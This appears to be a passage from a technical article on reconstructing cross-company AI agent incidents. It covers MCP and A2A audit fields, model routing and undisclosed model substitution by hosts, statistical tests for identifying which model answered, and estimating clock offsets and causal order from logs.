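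MCP also has its own logging feature, which lets a tool's server send log messages to the client. The July version deprecates it, so it still works and will remain for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt it. MCP's list of changes recommends OpenTelemetry instead, or standard error output for tools that run on the same machine as the client. A server may send these log messages only for requests in which the client asks for them.

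OpenTelemetry is better for most purposes, but the change may leave investigators with fewer copies of the evidence. Under the old feature, a warning such as "stock database not updated since yesterday" could have reached the supplier and stayed in its log. With OpenTelemetry, the warehouse company chooses where to send its records, usually its own monitoring system. The supplier would then have to ask for the warning after the incident.

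### Audit trails and agent identity on the roadmaps

MCP's maintainers know about some of these gaps. In a roadmap that predates the July specification, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed audit trails among the problems companies encounter when deploying MCP. The maintainers placed them under "enterprise readiness", which they called the least defined of their four priorities and which had no working group yet. They expected most of the work to become optional extensions so that the basic protocol would stay simple. That is reasonable for developers who connect an agent to tools on their own computers, but an audit extension would help with an incident between companies only if they had adopted it beforehand.

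Agent identity has become a priority in the next Model Context Protocol (MCP) roadmap, which Soria Parra (2026) introduced on August 22 in *The New MCP Roadmap*. According to the roadmap, MCP's authorization system assumes a person with a browser is there to give consent. The caller is increasingly an agent acting for an absent user, or a sub-agent that should have less authority than the agent that created it.

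Many servers still rely on pasted-in API keys, which do not identify the agent using them. The roadmap includes plans for DPoP, which ties a token to the caller's private key, as the `cnf` field does. The working group on agent identity was still forming in August.

### One delegated task

A2A has more identifiers that investigators can use. In round 14, the purchasing agent sends the sales agent an offer. The purchasing agent is the client and the sales agent is the server. The sales agent can reply directly or create a *task*, A2A's unit of work, which has its own ID and moves through states such as "working" and "completed". Suppose the sales agent creates one task per round. The main fields in version 1.0 of A2A's specification are:

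| Field | Chosen by | Status | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| `messageId` | The sender of the message | Required | The same message in both companies' logs |
| Task ID | Supplier | Required for every task | All the work on one offer |
| `contextId` | Usually the supplier | Required in the supplier's messages; optional in the retailer's | All 14 rounds of the negotiation |
| `role` | The sender of the message | Required | Whether the client or the server sent the message |
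| `parts` | The sender of the message | Required | The content, including the quantity offered |
| `referenceTaskIds` | The sender of the message | Optional | Earlier tasks that the message refers to |
| Task state and its time | Supplier | State required; time optional | When the supplier recorded a change |
| `artifacts` | Supplier | Optional | The task's results, such as a revised order |
| `A2A-Version` | Retailer | Required from version 1.0 on | The protocol version; if missing, 0.3 |

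Both companies can log all of these. The Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, which reproduces the project's advice to companies, recommends logging on both the client and the server.

The supplier's server gave round 14 a new trace ID, but replacing the A2A identifiers would have disrupted the negotiation. To continue a task, the purchasing agent has to send back the task ID that the supplier issued. An agent that cannot accept a client's context ID must reject the request instead of substituting its own. The two companies can therefore match their records of the negotiation even if neither uses tracing.

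If both copies of the resent offer described earlier have the same `messageId`, an investigator can see that they are one offer. But A2A lets each agent decide whether to check for duplicates. The supplier's agent may also repeat a notification until the retailer's server confirms it, so the retailer could log one change of state several times.

A task's message history may be incomplete. The agent that runs the task decides which messages to keep, and messages sent before the task existed may not be there. A2A recommends sending results as artifacts partly for this reason. If the sales agent put its final quantity in an ordinary message, that message could be missing from the history even if no one tampered with the record.

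The retailer can collect part of the supplier's record without asking anyone. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 1.0 added an operation called ListTasks, which returns the tasks a client has permission to see. The purchasing agent's software could request every task with the negotiation's context ID. The reply leaves out artifacts by default, so the software has to request them explicitly. The retailer should do this on the first day, because an agent may delete completed tasks and may return fewer messages than the client requested.

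A2A requires UTC for any times it includes, but the time on a task's state is optional and messages have no time field. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) uses a beginner's example to show how an extension, an optional addition that anyone can publish, can add times to messages and artifacts. Without such an extension, the retailer and the supplier have to rely on their own logs to date each offer.

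### Signed descriptions of agents

An A2A server publishes an agent card, which describes the agent's skills, its web address and how to log in. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the agent's name, description and version as required. Digital signatures and the organization that provides the agent are optional, so a valid card might not name the company responsible for the agent.

A card's signature does not cover the agent's messages, so the sales agent's signed card is not evidence that the agent offered any particular quantity. The supplier can replace the card when it updates the agent, so the retailer should keep the version it used and the public key that verifies the signature.

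The retailer receives a card for the sales agent, but the purchasing agent can act as a client without publishing one. A2A relies on ordinary web credentials to identify the client, and the `role` field records only whether a message came from the client or the server. The supplier needs something like the delegation token described earlier to find out which of the retailer's 40 purchasing agents made an offer.

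### Nested traces between agents

A2A lets agents work together without revealing their plans or tools, so the supplier doesn't have to mention the stock lookup in its reply. The 2025 version of A2A's guide for companies recommends that clients and servers take part in distributed tracing and pass trace IDs in the standard HTTP headers. This goes further than MCP, which only defines where the trace IDs go. Even if the supplier follows this advice, the record of the lookup stays in the supplier's tracing system.

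A traceability extension could give the retailer some of that record. Stephens and colleagues, at Google, describe a log called a `ResponseTrace`, in which an agent lists the requests it made while doing a task. Each step is either a `ToolInvocation` (a call to a tool) or an `AgentInvocation` (a call to another agent). If the second agent also supports the extension, its steps can be nested inside the step in which the first agent called it.

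In round 14, the purchasing agent's trace would contain an `AgentInvocation` for the sales agent, and inside it a `ToolInvocation` for the stock lookup. The retailer would learn that the offer had depended on an outside tool, possibly one it had never heard of. It would know to ask the supplier about the warehouse company before that company's records expired.

The nesting would stop there, because the stock-lookup tool is not an agent and would return no trace of its own. The trace also lists the sales agent's requests but not its reasons for proposing a quantity. The supplier's software writes the supplier's part of the trace, so the retailer has to trust that that part is complete.

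The supplier may not want to provide the trace, since it could reveal which warehouse company it uses and how often it checks stock. The retailer's agent can ask for an extension in a request header, but if the sales agent does not support the requested version, A2A recommends that it normally continue without the extension. A retailer that wants these traces should make them a condition of the standing agreement. The companies could agree to keep the nested steps sealed until there is a dispute, to protect the supplier's business information.

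### What each protocol can answer

These are the answers an investigator can expect if the companies logged their messages in full:

| Question | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Which company made the request? | The credential may show this; `clientInfo` is unverified | The credential may show this; the messages do not name the client's company |
| Which instance acted? | No standard field | No standard field |
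| Who authorized the request? | Only through the credential or token | Only through the credential or token |
| Which reply belongs to which request? | Request ID, together with other details because IDs can repeat | Task ID and message IDs |
| Which requests belong to the same job? | Only a handle or trace ID, if there is one | Context ID |
| What did each side send? | Arguments and results | Message parts and artifacts, though the task history may omit messages |
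| When did it happen? | Only from each company's own log | Sometimes from the task's state; otherwise from each company's own log |
| What did the other side do to produce its answer? | No standard field | Only through the traceability extension |
| Which version of the tool or agent was involved? | Server version, if included; tools have no version number | Agent version, from the card in use at the time |
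| Which model was involved? | No standard field | No standard field |
| Has anyone altered the logs? | Needs separate protection, such as signed logs | Needs separate protection; a card's signature covers only the card |

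## Finding out which model answered

MCP and A2A messages do not identify the model behind an agent, and the retailer's log records only the model that the purchasing agent requested from the router. If the agent accepted 900 units because a weaker model had answered in round 14, the retailer might not be able to tell from the log.

### Why the name in the request can mislead

Many model names are aliases. A provider may offer a general name that always refers to its newest version, so the same name in logs from March and October can mean different models. Asking for a dated version helps, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that providers may still change the software and hardware behind it, or modify the model itself to block new attacks.

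A customer can also give a router a list of fallback models. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the router normally tries the hosts of the first model before moving to the next, but customers can have it pool the hosts of every listed model and pick the fastest or cheapest. In one example from the documentation, the list contains models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and any of these models could answer.

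Several companies may host the same model. By default, OpenRouter compares them on price, speed and reliability, then picks one at random, favoring the better ones. It measures recent traffic and adjusts within minutes, so nobody can deduce afterward from these rules which host it picked. Follow-up requests stay with one host while that host still has the conversation in its cache. If the 14 rounds were weekly, the cache would probably have expired each time, and each round could have gone to a different host.

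Hosts can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights (its learned numbers) in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at 8. The loss of quality is often small. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model on a general-knowledge benchmark, where it scored 78.2 percent in its original form and 77.8 percent at 8 bits. Even when the average loss is small, the quantized model may give a different answer in a particular negotiation.

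The company that runs a product may also change instructions that the customer never sees, and an investigator who knows only the model's name would miss the change. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in products such as Claude Code, its coding agent. The API was unaffected. InfoQ (2026) describes one of the changes, a system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final responses. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but broader tests later found a 3 percent drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the limit after four days.

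Some sellers appear to substitute a cheaper model on purpose. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied resellers that offer access to well-known models without disclosing where they send requests. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

### One request through a router

Suppose the router in the example works like OpenRouter and picks a host for the prompt in round 14. If that host fails, the router picks one of the remaining hosts, unless the retailer has turned fallback off.

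The answer comes with a model name and a generation ID, which the router assigns to that answer. It may also include a `system_fingerprint`, a short code for the configuration the host was running. Different codes on two answers suggest that the host changed something between them. The code is optional, and usually only the host can explain what it stands for.

The retailer can later use the generation ID to retrieve more information, through the operation that OpenRouter documents in *Get request & usage metadata for a generation*. The table combines fields from OpenRouter's documentation and from Docs.rs' *openrouter_api 0.6.0*, which documents a software library for using the service:

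| Field | Contents | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Generation ID | The router's number for the answer | Joins the retailer's log to the router's |
| Upstream ID | The host's number for the same request, if available | Joins the router's log to the host's |
| Model | The model used | Can be compared with the model requested |
| Provider name | The host that served the request | Identifies the next company to contact |
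| Provider responses | Each host's response, including fallback attempts | Shows whether another host failed first |
| Router | The routing service used, such as `openrouter/auto` | Shows whether the router chose the model as well as the host |
| Cache source ID | The original generation, if the router reused a saved answer | Shows that no model ran for this request |
| Creation time | When the router created the record | Places the answer in the timeline |

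The upstream ID is the most urgent of these to obtain, because the host may delete its records within 30 days. The router's record shows where the request went, but the router has to rely on the host to run the model the host advertises.

### Anthropic's misrouted requests

Even an honest host can be wrong about what its servers are doing. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. The company's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), blames three overlapping bugs. One of them sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a feature Anthropic had not yet released, a context window of one million tokens. (A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.)

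The bug began on August 5 and affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, 30 days after the bug began. On September 12 it announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes of the reported problems. It published the postmortem on September 17. A customer who first learned of the bug that day, and whose prompts were deleted after 30 days, would already have lost the prompts from the bug's first 13 days.

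Two other bugs made the evidence harder to interpret. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration. The three bugs affected different models and platforms at different rates. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying this produced "a confusing mix of reports". Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from examining many of the conversations that had gone wrong.

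Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. With the bug that removed likely tokens, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce this bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the related change there as a precaution.

The misrouting was also "sticky", meaning once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. If each of the purchasing agent's 14 rounds had run an independent 16 percent risk, there would be a 91 percent chance that the bug affected at least one round. If the whole negotiation had stayed on one server, the chance would be only 16 percent, but the bug could then have affected every round.

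How often the bug occurred also depended on the host. It affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI. If a router's records showed that a request had gone to Bedrock, this bug was therefore an unlikely explanation.

### Identifying a model from its answers

Without reliable records, an investigator can try to identify a model from the text it produces. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a test that many later studies use for comparison. An auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to an endpoint, the address where a host offers what it says is the same model. Because language models normally choose each token partly at random, the auditor collects several answers to each prompt and tests whether both sets could have come from the same source.

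The test measures the distance between the two sets, called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p*′ are two answers from the trusted copy, and *q* and *q*′ are two answers from the endpoint, all to the same prompt. E is the average over all pairs and prompts. The function *k* measures how similar two answers are. The version Gao and colleagues prefer counts the positions where both answers have the same token.

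Suppose that two 50-token answers match at 12 positions on average when both come from the trusted copy, at 14 when both come from the endpoint, and at 9 when one comes from each. The MMD is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If both sets came from the same model with the same settings, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

To find out whether an MMD of 8 could be due to chance, the auditor can mix the answers, divide them at random into two new sets and calculate the MMD again, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 percent of these random divisions produce an MMD of 8 or more, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

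Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source, with up to 50 tokens per answer. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent for quantized and watermarked models. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from the full-precision original. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it caught every swap between different models except some within the Llama family, where it caught about three in four.

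They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity may still have been running Llama 3 8B, because its answers were less varied than Meta's, and a lower temperature (the setting that controls randomness) could explain that.

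Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says none of the companies saw the results before publication. The code is public, so others can check the method.

### When a host tries to avoid detection

Gao and colleagues' test works best if a host treats every request alike. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from an 8-bit version of a model with answers from the original, as a dishonest host might. Once 20 percent of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged the mixture no more often than it would flag the original alone. A host could also recognize popular test prompts and send only those to the original.

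Simpler checks did worse. Asking a model its name fails if the host's system prompt gives it another one, and models rarely reported their own size or precision correctly. In earlier work, software trained to recognize a model's style told different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy. But when Cai and colleagues used similar software to separate quantized models from the originals, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

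Newer methods are meant to distinguish a different model from the same model with different settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged 78 percent of swaps to a different model and only 8 percent of small changes in temperature. But it also flagged 61 percent of changes between minimum and high reasoning effort. A host can reduce reasoning effort without changing the model, so an investigator who gets a positive result still has to rule out a change in reasoning effort.

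*API-TAIL* (2026) allows for a wider range of legitimate differences in setup, including temperature, default system prompts and the software that runs the model. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how likely that model would have been to produce each answer. This requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use the method on closed models such as Claude.

Zhang and colleagues studied 17 resellers of access to AI models, which were used in a total of 187 academic papers. The study excluded OpenRouter, which discloses its routing. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the resellers with LLMmap, a program that asks a set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 endpoints, the match was not the model the reseller claimed to provide.

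Zhang and colleagues also checked the methods on six endpoints of their own, where they knew which model was running. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.67 percent and missed 18.67 percent. At LLMmap's rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so the 11 failures are strong evidence that some of these resellers were not serving the models they advertised.

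With the same error rates, a failed test is much weaker evidence against a single host with a good reputation. If one in 100 such hosts substitutes models, only about 24 percent of those that fail the test would actually be doing so.

LLMmap can also identify only models it was built to recognize. It matched two resellers' versions of GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, yet they scored only about 2 and 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics benchmark. A model as small as GLM-4-9B would be unlikely to do so well. The match is probably better evidence that the answers were unlike GPT-5's than that GLM-4-9B wrote them.

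Passing the test can mislead too. The model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but its score on medical exam questions fell from about 84 percent on Google's own service to 37 percent on the resellers' services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had disabled or sharply limited the model's reasoning to save money.

### Testing an endpoint after the incident

The purchasing agent accepted the order in October, so the retailer can't establish which model the host was serving then by testing it in November. A fallback that lasted ten minutes, or a routing bug that the host has since fixed, would not affect the new answers. Zhang and colleagues warn that an endpoint that passes a test may serve a different model later. A failed test doesn't settle the question either, because the host may have changed models after the incident.

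The retailer has the answers from the incident, but there may be too few of them. Gao and colleagues' test compares several answers to the same prompt, but the purchasing agent probably sent each prompt only once. If the model's weights are public, an investigator could calculate how likely the model was to produce each saved answer, as *API-TAIL* does, though 14 answers may not be enough for a firm result.

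*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which an outsider has to check a model afterward without having chosen the prompts or seen the host's logs. Its method uses the reasoning summaries that some services display, so the retailer could try it only if its agent had saved them.

Even a successful test may show only how often a host switched models. If an investigator establishes that a host answered 20 percent of its requests with a cheaper model, the chance that it did so in round 14 is 20 percent, unless other evidence changes the odds.

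Regular monitoring before the incident would help more. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which a model's top candidates for the next token are almost equally likely, so even a small change to the model visibly shifts its answers. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a way to detect even a single step of additional training from the token probabilities a host reports, but only 23 percent of reachable OpenRouter endpoints returned them.

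If someone ran such checks the day before and the day after round 14, the results could show whether the endpoint changed in between. The checks would probably miss a single misrouted request, but the investigator should still ask the host's other customers, and researchers who monitor these services, for any results from that week.

### Records that could settle the question

Records from the time of the incident are better evidence than later tests. These are the main possibilities:

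| Record | What it could establish about round 14 | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router's generation record | The host and model the router used | None beyond the router's normal service | Does not verify what the host ran |
| Answer signed by the host | That the host named a particular model for this answer | Very little computing time | The host could be lying or mistaken |
| Hardware attestation | The software and weights on the machine that answered | About 3 percent lower output on a busy server in one test | The host has to set it up in advance |
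| Stored token probabilities | Whether the answer fits the named model | About 80 kilobytes for 500 tokens with 20 probabilities each | Needs a trusted copy of the model |
| Cryptographic proof | That a particular model calculated the answer | 41 minutes per prediction for a small image model in 2022 | Too slow for large language models when Gao and colleagues reviewed it in 2024 |

Signed answers would not have exposed Anthropic's routing bug, because the company would have signed them believing that the right servers had produced them.

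Hardware attestation relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot secretly change. When the model's software starts, the hardware signs hashes of the software and weights. The customer compares these with the hashes expected for the advertised model. To tie the attestation to one answer, the protected software must also sign that answer with a key the attestation covers. The retailer would need to save both the attestation and the signed answer.

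Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown from attestation by running a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip. The first token took 9 to 16 percent longer to arrive. Total output fell by 15 percent when the server handled one request at a time, but by less than 3 percent when it handled 64. Commercial hosts usually serve many customers at once, so the figure for 64 requests is more relevant.

Attestation requires the customer to trust the chipmaker, and it does not show that the software works correctly. A server running Anthropic's faulty compiler could have produced a valid attestation. An outsider can check that a closed model's weights match a hash the provider published, but cannot inspect the weights themselves.

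An investigator can use token probabilities to check which model gave an answer, without special hardware. The investigator gives the saved prompt and answer to a trusted copy of the model and compares the probability it assigns to each token with the one the host reported. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because Cai and colleagues found that these probabilities vary slightly when the same model runs on different chips or software. For a closed model, only the provider has a trusted copy, so it would be checking its own service.

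The agent also has to request the probabilities when it sends the prompt, and some hosts don't offer them. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed four of 11 providers as returning none, including Anthropic and AWS Bedrock.

The retailer can make a future inquiry much easier by limiting the router's choices. It can restrict the purchasing agent to one host, turn off fallback, ask for a dated version of the model and save the generation ID with every answer. The agent would then stop working whenever that host was down, but the retailer should accept this because a purchasing agent can usually wait an hour to revise an order.

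## Putting events from different clocks in order

Suppose the retailer tries to cancel the round 14 order just as the supplier is confirming it. The supplier's log shows that the sales agent sent its confirmation at 10:00:00.250. The retailer's log shows that the purchasing agent sent its cancellation at 10:00:00.400. If the confirmation came first, the retailer may have to pay for 900 units. Sorting the entries by time puts the confirmation first, but the times come from different companies' clocks.

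If each clock may be wrong by up to 200 milliseconds either way, the supplier sent the confirmation between 10:00:00.050 and 10:00:00.450, and the retailer sent the cancellation between 10:00:00.200 and 10:00:00.600. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the timestamps alone which message was sent first. The logged times differ by 150 milliseconds, but they would have to differ by more than 400, the sum of the two possible errors, to establish the order.

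### Why a logged time may be wrong

The difference between two clocks at one moment is the clock offset. It changes because clocks run at slightly different rates, which is called drift. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, puts the rate error of a typical crystal clock at no more than one part in a million. At that rate, an uncorrected clock takes more than two days to drift by 200 milliseconds. Mills (2010), in *NTPv4 Specification*, gives an example in which two clocks' rates differ by 100 parts per million. Those clocks would drift 200 milliseconds apart in 33 minutes.

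Correcting a clock can also put a log's times out of order. If a computer sets its clock back, a later event may get an earlier time than the one before it. When ordering entries within a single log, investigators should therefore prefer sequence numbers, if there are any, to times.

Time zones cause larger errors that are usually easier to spot. An entry marked 10:00 without a time zone could be several hours from another company's 10:00. In most of the United States, 01:30 occurred twice on November 1, 2026, when the clocks went back.

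Rounding loses information too. If both companies had recorded only whole seconds, the confirmation and the cancellation would both have the time 10:00:00. If a log drops the fraction instead of rounding to the nearest second, its timestamps can be almost a full second early.

Finally, a program may log an event some time after it happens. The supplier's web server might receive the cancellation, put it in a queue and pass it to the sales agent three seconds later. Some logging services also stamp an entry with the time it reaches them, not the time the program wrote it. Investigators need to ask each company which step sets the recorded time.

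### Estimating the offset from matched messages

The order of the confirmation and the cancellation depends only on the offset between the two companies' clocks, so an investigator does not need to know the correct time. The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which most computers use to set their clocks, includes a way to estimate this offset. One computer sends a request and another replies, and they record four times between them. Any request and reply that both companies logged can serve the same purpose, such as the retailer's offer and the supplier's confirmation:

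| Time | Event | Clock | Logged time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t0* | Retailer sends the offer | Retailer's | 09:59:58.000 |
| *t1* | Supplier receives the offer | Supplier's | 09:59:57.930 |
| *t2* | Supplier sends the confirmation | Supplier's | 10:00:00.250 |
| *t3* | Retailer receives the confirmation | Retailer's | 10:00:00.420 |

The offer seems to arrive 70 milliseconds before the retailer sends it, so the supplier's clock must be behind the retailer's.

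Let θ be the supplier's clock minus the retailer's, *u* the offer's travel time and *v* the confirmation's travel time. Then:

*t1* − *t0* = θ + *u*

*t2* − *t3* = θ − *v*

Adding the two equations and dividing by 2 gives:

((*t1* − *t0*) + (*t2* − *t3*)) / 2 = θ + (*u* − *v*) / 2

The left side is the NTP estimate of the offset. Its error is (*u* − *v*) / 2, which is zero if the two messages took equally long. The investigator does not know *u* or *v*, but can calculate their sum, the round-trip delay, as (*t3* − *t0*) − (*t2* − *t1*). Neither travel time can be negative, so the error is at most half the round-trip delay.

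In the example, the estimate is (−70 − 170) / 2 = −120 milliseconds. The round-trip delay is 2,420 − 2,320 = 100 milliseconds, so the error is at most half that, or 50 milliseconds. The supplier's clock was therefore between 70 and 170 milliseconds behind the retailer's. On the retailer's clock, the supplier sent the confirmation between 10:00:00.320 and 10:00:00.420, and the retailer sent the cancellation at 10:00:00.400. The range is much narrower than before, but it still includes the time of the cancellation, so the order remains unknown.

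The middle of the range, 10:00:00.370, would put the confirmation first, but that figure assumes messages take equally long in both directions, and on the internet they often don't. In *iHorology*, Mani, Cao and colleagues (2020) compared travel times in each direction between Sydney and 462 top-level time servers around the world over two months. They found that only 40 percent of the differences they measured would cause an error below one millisecond, and that errors can reach hundreds of milliseconds. Two companies in the same country would probably see smaller errors, because Sydney is far from most of these servers, but an investigator should still report the whole range.

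More messages can narrow the range. Every message from the retailer to the supplier sets a minimum for how far the supplier's clock was behind, and every message in the other direction sets a maximum. If the supplier logged the arrival of the cancellation at 10:00:00.300, its clock must have been at least 100 milliseconds behind, because the cancellation could not arrive before the retailer sent it. That puts the confirmation between 10:00:00.350 and 10:00:00.420.

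Suppose the two companies' other agents also exchanged many messages within a minute of the confirmation. The fastest of these might show that the supplier's clock was 118 to 128 milliseconds behind. Drift of 100 parts per million could add 6 milliseconds of error in a minute, which would widen the range to 112 to 134 milliseconds. The supplier would then have sent the confirmation by 10:00:00.384 at the latest, at least 16 milliseconds before the cancellation.

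These limits are valid only if each company logs outgoing messages no later than it sends them and incoming messages no earlier than it receives them. Logging a received message late only widens the range, but logging a sent message late can make the range too narrow and leave investigators confident in a wrong answer.

### Lamport's "happened before"

If the ranges still overlap, the messages themselves may show the order. Lamport defined an order that does not depend on clocks. He treats each process, such as a program running on one machine, as a sequence of events. Event *a* "happened before" event *b* if any of these is true:

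- They are in the same process, and *a* comes before *b*.
- *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Lamport calls the "happened before" relation a partial order because it leaves some pairs of events unordered.

A reply that quotes a message's identifier is good evidence of order. If the supplier's confirmation contains the offer's `messageId`, and that identifier is a long random string, the supplier must have received the offer before sending the confirmation, even if both clocks are wrong by a day. An identifier that someone could guess, such as the next order number in a series, is much weaker evidence. A span's parent link also indicates order, but trace headers can be forged.

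Investigators can also use business data to work out which event came first. Suppose the warehouse company's stock figure rose once that morning, from 480 to 5,200, and the sales agent's lookup returned 5,200. The rise must have happened before the lookup returned. If the sales agent then proposed a larger quantity after reading the result, the rise may have prompted the proposal. If the lookup had returned 480 instead, the rise could not have influenced the proposal through that lookup.

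The cancellation does not quote the confirmation, and the confirmation does not quote the cancellation. According to the retailer's log, the confirmation arrived 20 milliseconds after the purchasing agent sent the cancellation. The two messages crossed, so they are concurrent. This table assigns two kinds of *logical clock*, which count events instead of measuring time, to the six events in the exchange:

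| Event | Lamport's clock | Vector clock (retailer, supplier) |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer sends the offer | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Supplier receives the offer | 2 | (1, 1) |
| Supplier sends the confirmation | 3 | (1, 2) |
| Retailer sends the cancellation | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Retailer receives the confirmation | 4 | (3, 2) |
| Supplier receives the cancellation | 4 | (2, 3) |

With Lamport's clock, each process adds one to its counter at every event and includes the number in each message it sends. A process that receives a higher number raises its own counter above it. An event that happened before another always has the lower number, but a lower number does not prove that an event happened first. For example, the cancellation has a 2 and the confirmation a 3, although they are concurrent.

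Computers can sort events by these numbers and break ties with a fixed rule, so that they all agree on one complete order. Lamport points out that this order is partly arbitrary. Another valid set of numbers could reverse the order of the confirmation and the cancellation, so an investigator should not present the sorted list as the order in which events happened.

*The meaning of "time" in a distributed system* (Anderson, 2007) credits vector clocks to Mattern in 1989. These clocks keep a separate counter for each process. When a process receives a message, it sets each counter to the higher of its own value and the message's, then adds one to its own counter. One event happened before another only if none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. The offer, at (1, 0), therefore comes before the confirmation, at (1, 2). The cancellation, at (2, 0), has a higher first counter than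 the confirmation but a lower second one, so these two events are concurrent.

The six events form 15 pairs, and the vector clocks order 12 of them. Timestamps can order one of the other three, because the supplier received the offer more than two seconds before the retailer sent the cancellation. It remains unknown which of the two agents' crossing messages was sent first and which arrived first.

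MCP and A2A have no standard field for a vector clock, but an investigator can calculate one afterward from matched records. A company's log usually combines entries from several machines, so the investigator should treat each machine as a separate process. Otherwise, two entries could appear to be in a reliable order only because one machine's clock was slow.

Lamport's definition covers only messages that the system records. In his example, a person makes a request on one computer and then phones a friend, who makes another request on a second computer. The system may put the second request first because it has no record of the call. An employee of the retailer could likewise have phoned the supplier about the cancellation. "Concurrent" therefore means only that the records contain no path between two events, and one may still have influenced the other. A path shows only that the first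 event could have influenced the second.

### Building the timeline

An investigator can combine these methods in four steps:

1. Estimate the offset between each pair of clocks from matched messages, using those closest in time to the disputed events.
2. Choose one clock as the reference and give each event the earliest and latest time it could have happened on that clock.
3. Add the order that messages and individual logs establish, and use it to narrow the ranges. A reply, for example, cannot be earlier than the message it quotes.
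4. Publish the resulting partial order, with the evidence for each link and a list of the pairs that remain undecided.

The retailer and the warehouse company exchange no messages, so the investigator has to compare their clocks through the supplier's, and the errors in the two comparisons add up. If the estimated difference between the retailer's and supplier's clocks may be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, and the one between the supplier's and warehouse company's by up to 30, the combined estimate may be wrong by up to 80.

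Sometimes the third step produces a contradiction, such as a reply that seems to come before its question. A clock may have jumped, the investigator may have matched the wrong records, or someone may have changed a log. The published timeline should keep the original times so that others can look for the mistake.

When an investigator can't tell which of two events came first, the order may not matter. Suppose the contract allows a cancellation only until the supplier confirms, and a cancellation counts from its arrival. The supplier's log has both times on one clock, with the confirmation at 10:00:00.250 and the cancellation's arrival at 10:00:00.300. The investigator doesn't need to compare clocks, but does need to check that the supplier has not falsified its log. The investigator may instead need to know whether the confirmation prompted the cancellation. The messages crossed, so the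 purchasing agent had not received the confirmation when it sent the cancellation, and could have learned that the supplier had agreed only from another source.

### What trading rules require

Financial regulators set limits on clock error in advance. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025), trading venues and the firms that use them have to keep their clocks close to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The clock rules have applied since March 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) set these limits:

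| Activity | Maximum difference from UTC | Timestamp precision |
|---|---|---|
| Trading venue that takes more than 1 millisecond to process an order | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond or finer |
| Trading venue that takes 1 millisecond or less | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds or finer |
| Firm using high-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds or finer |
| Voice trading, negotiated trades, and quote requests that people answer | 1 second | 1 second or finer |

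Clock error and timestamp precision have separate limits because extra decimal places do not make a clock more accurate. A high-frequency trader's clock can be wrong by a thousand times the smallest unit it records. Venues and their users must also identify exactly where their systems apply a timestamp, show that this point stays the same, and review their compliance every year.

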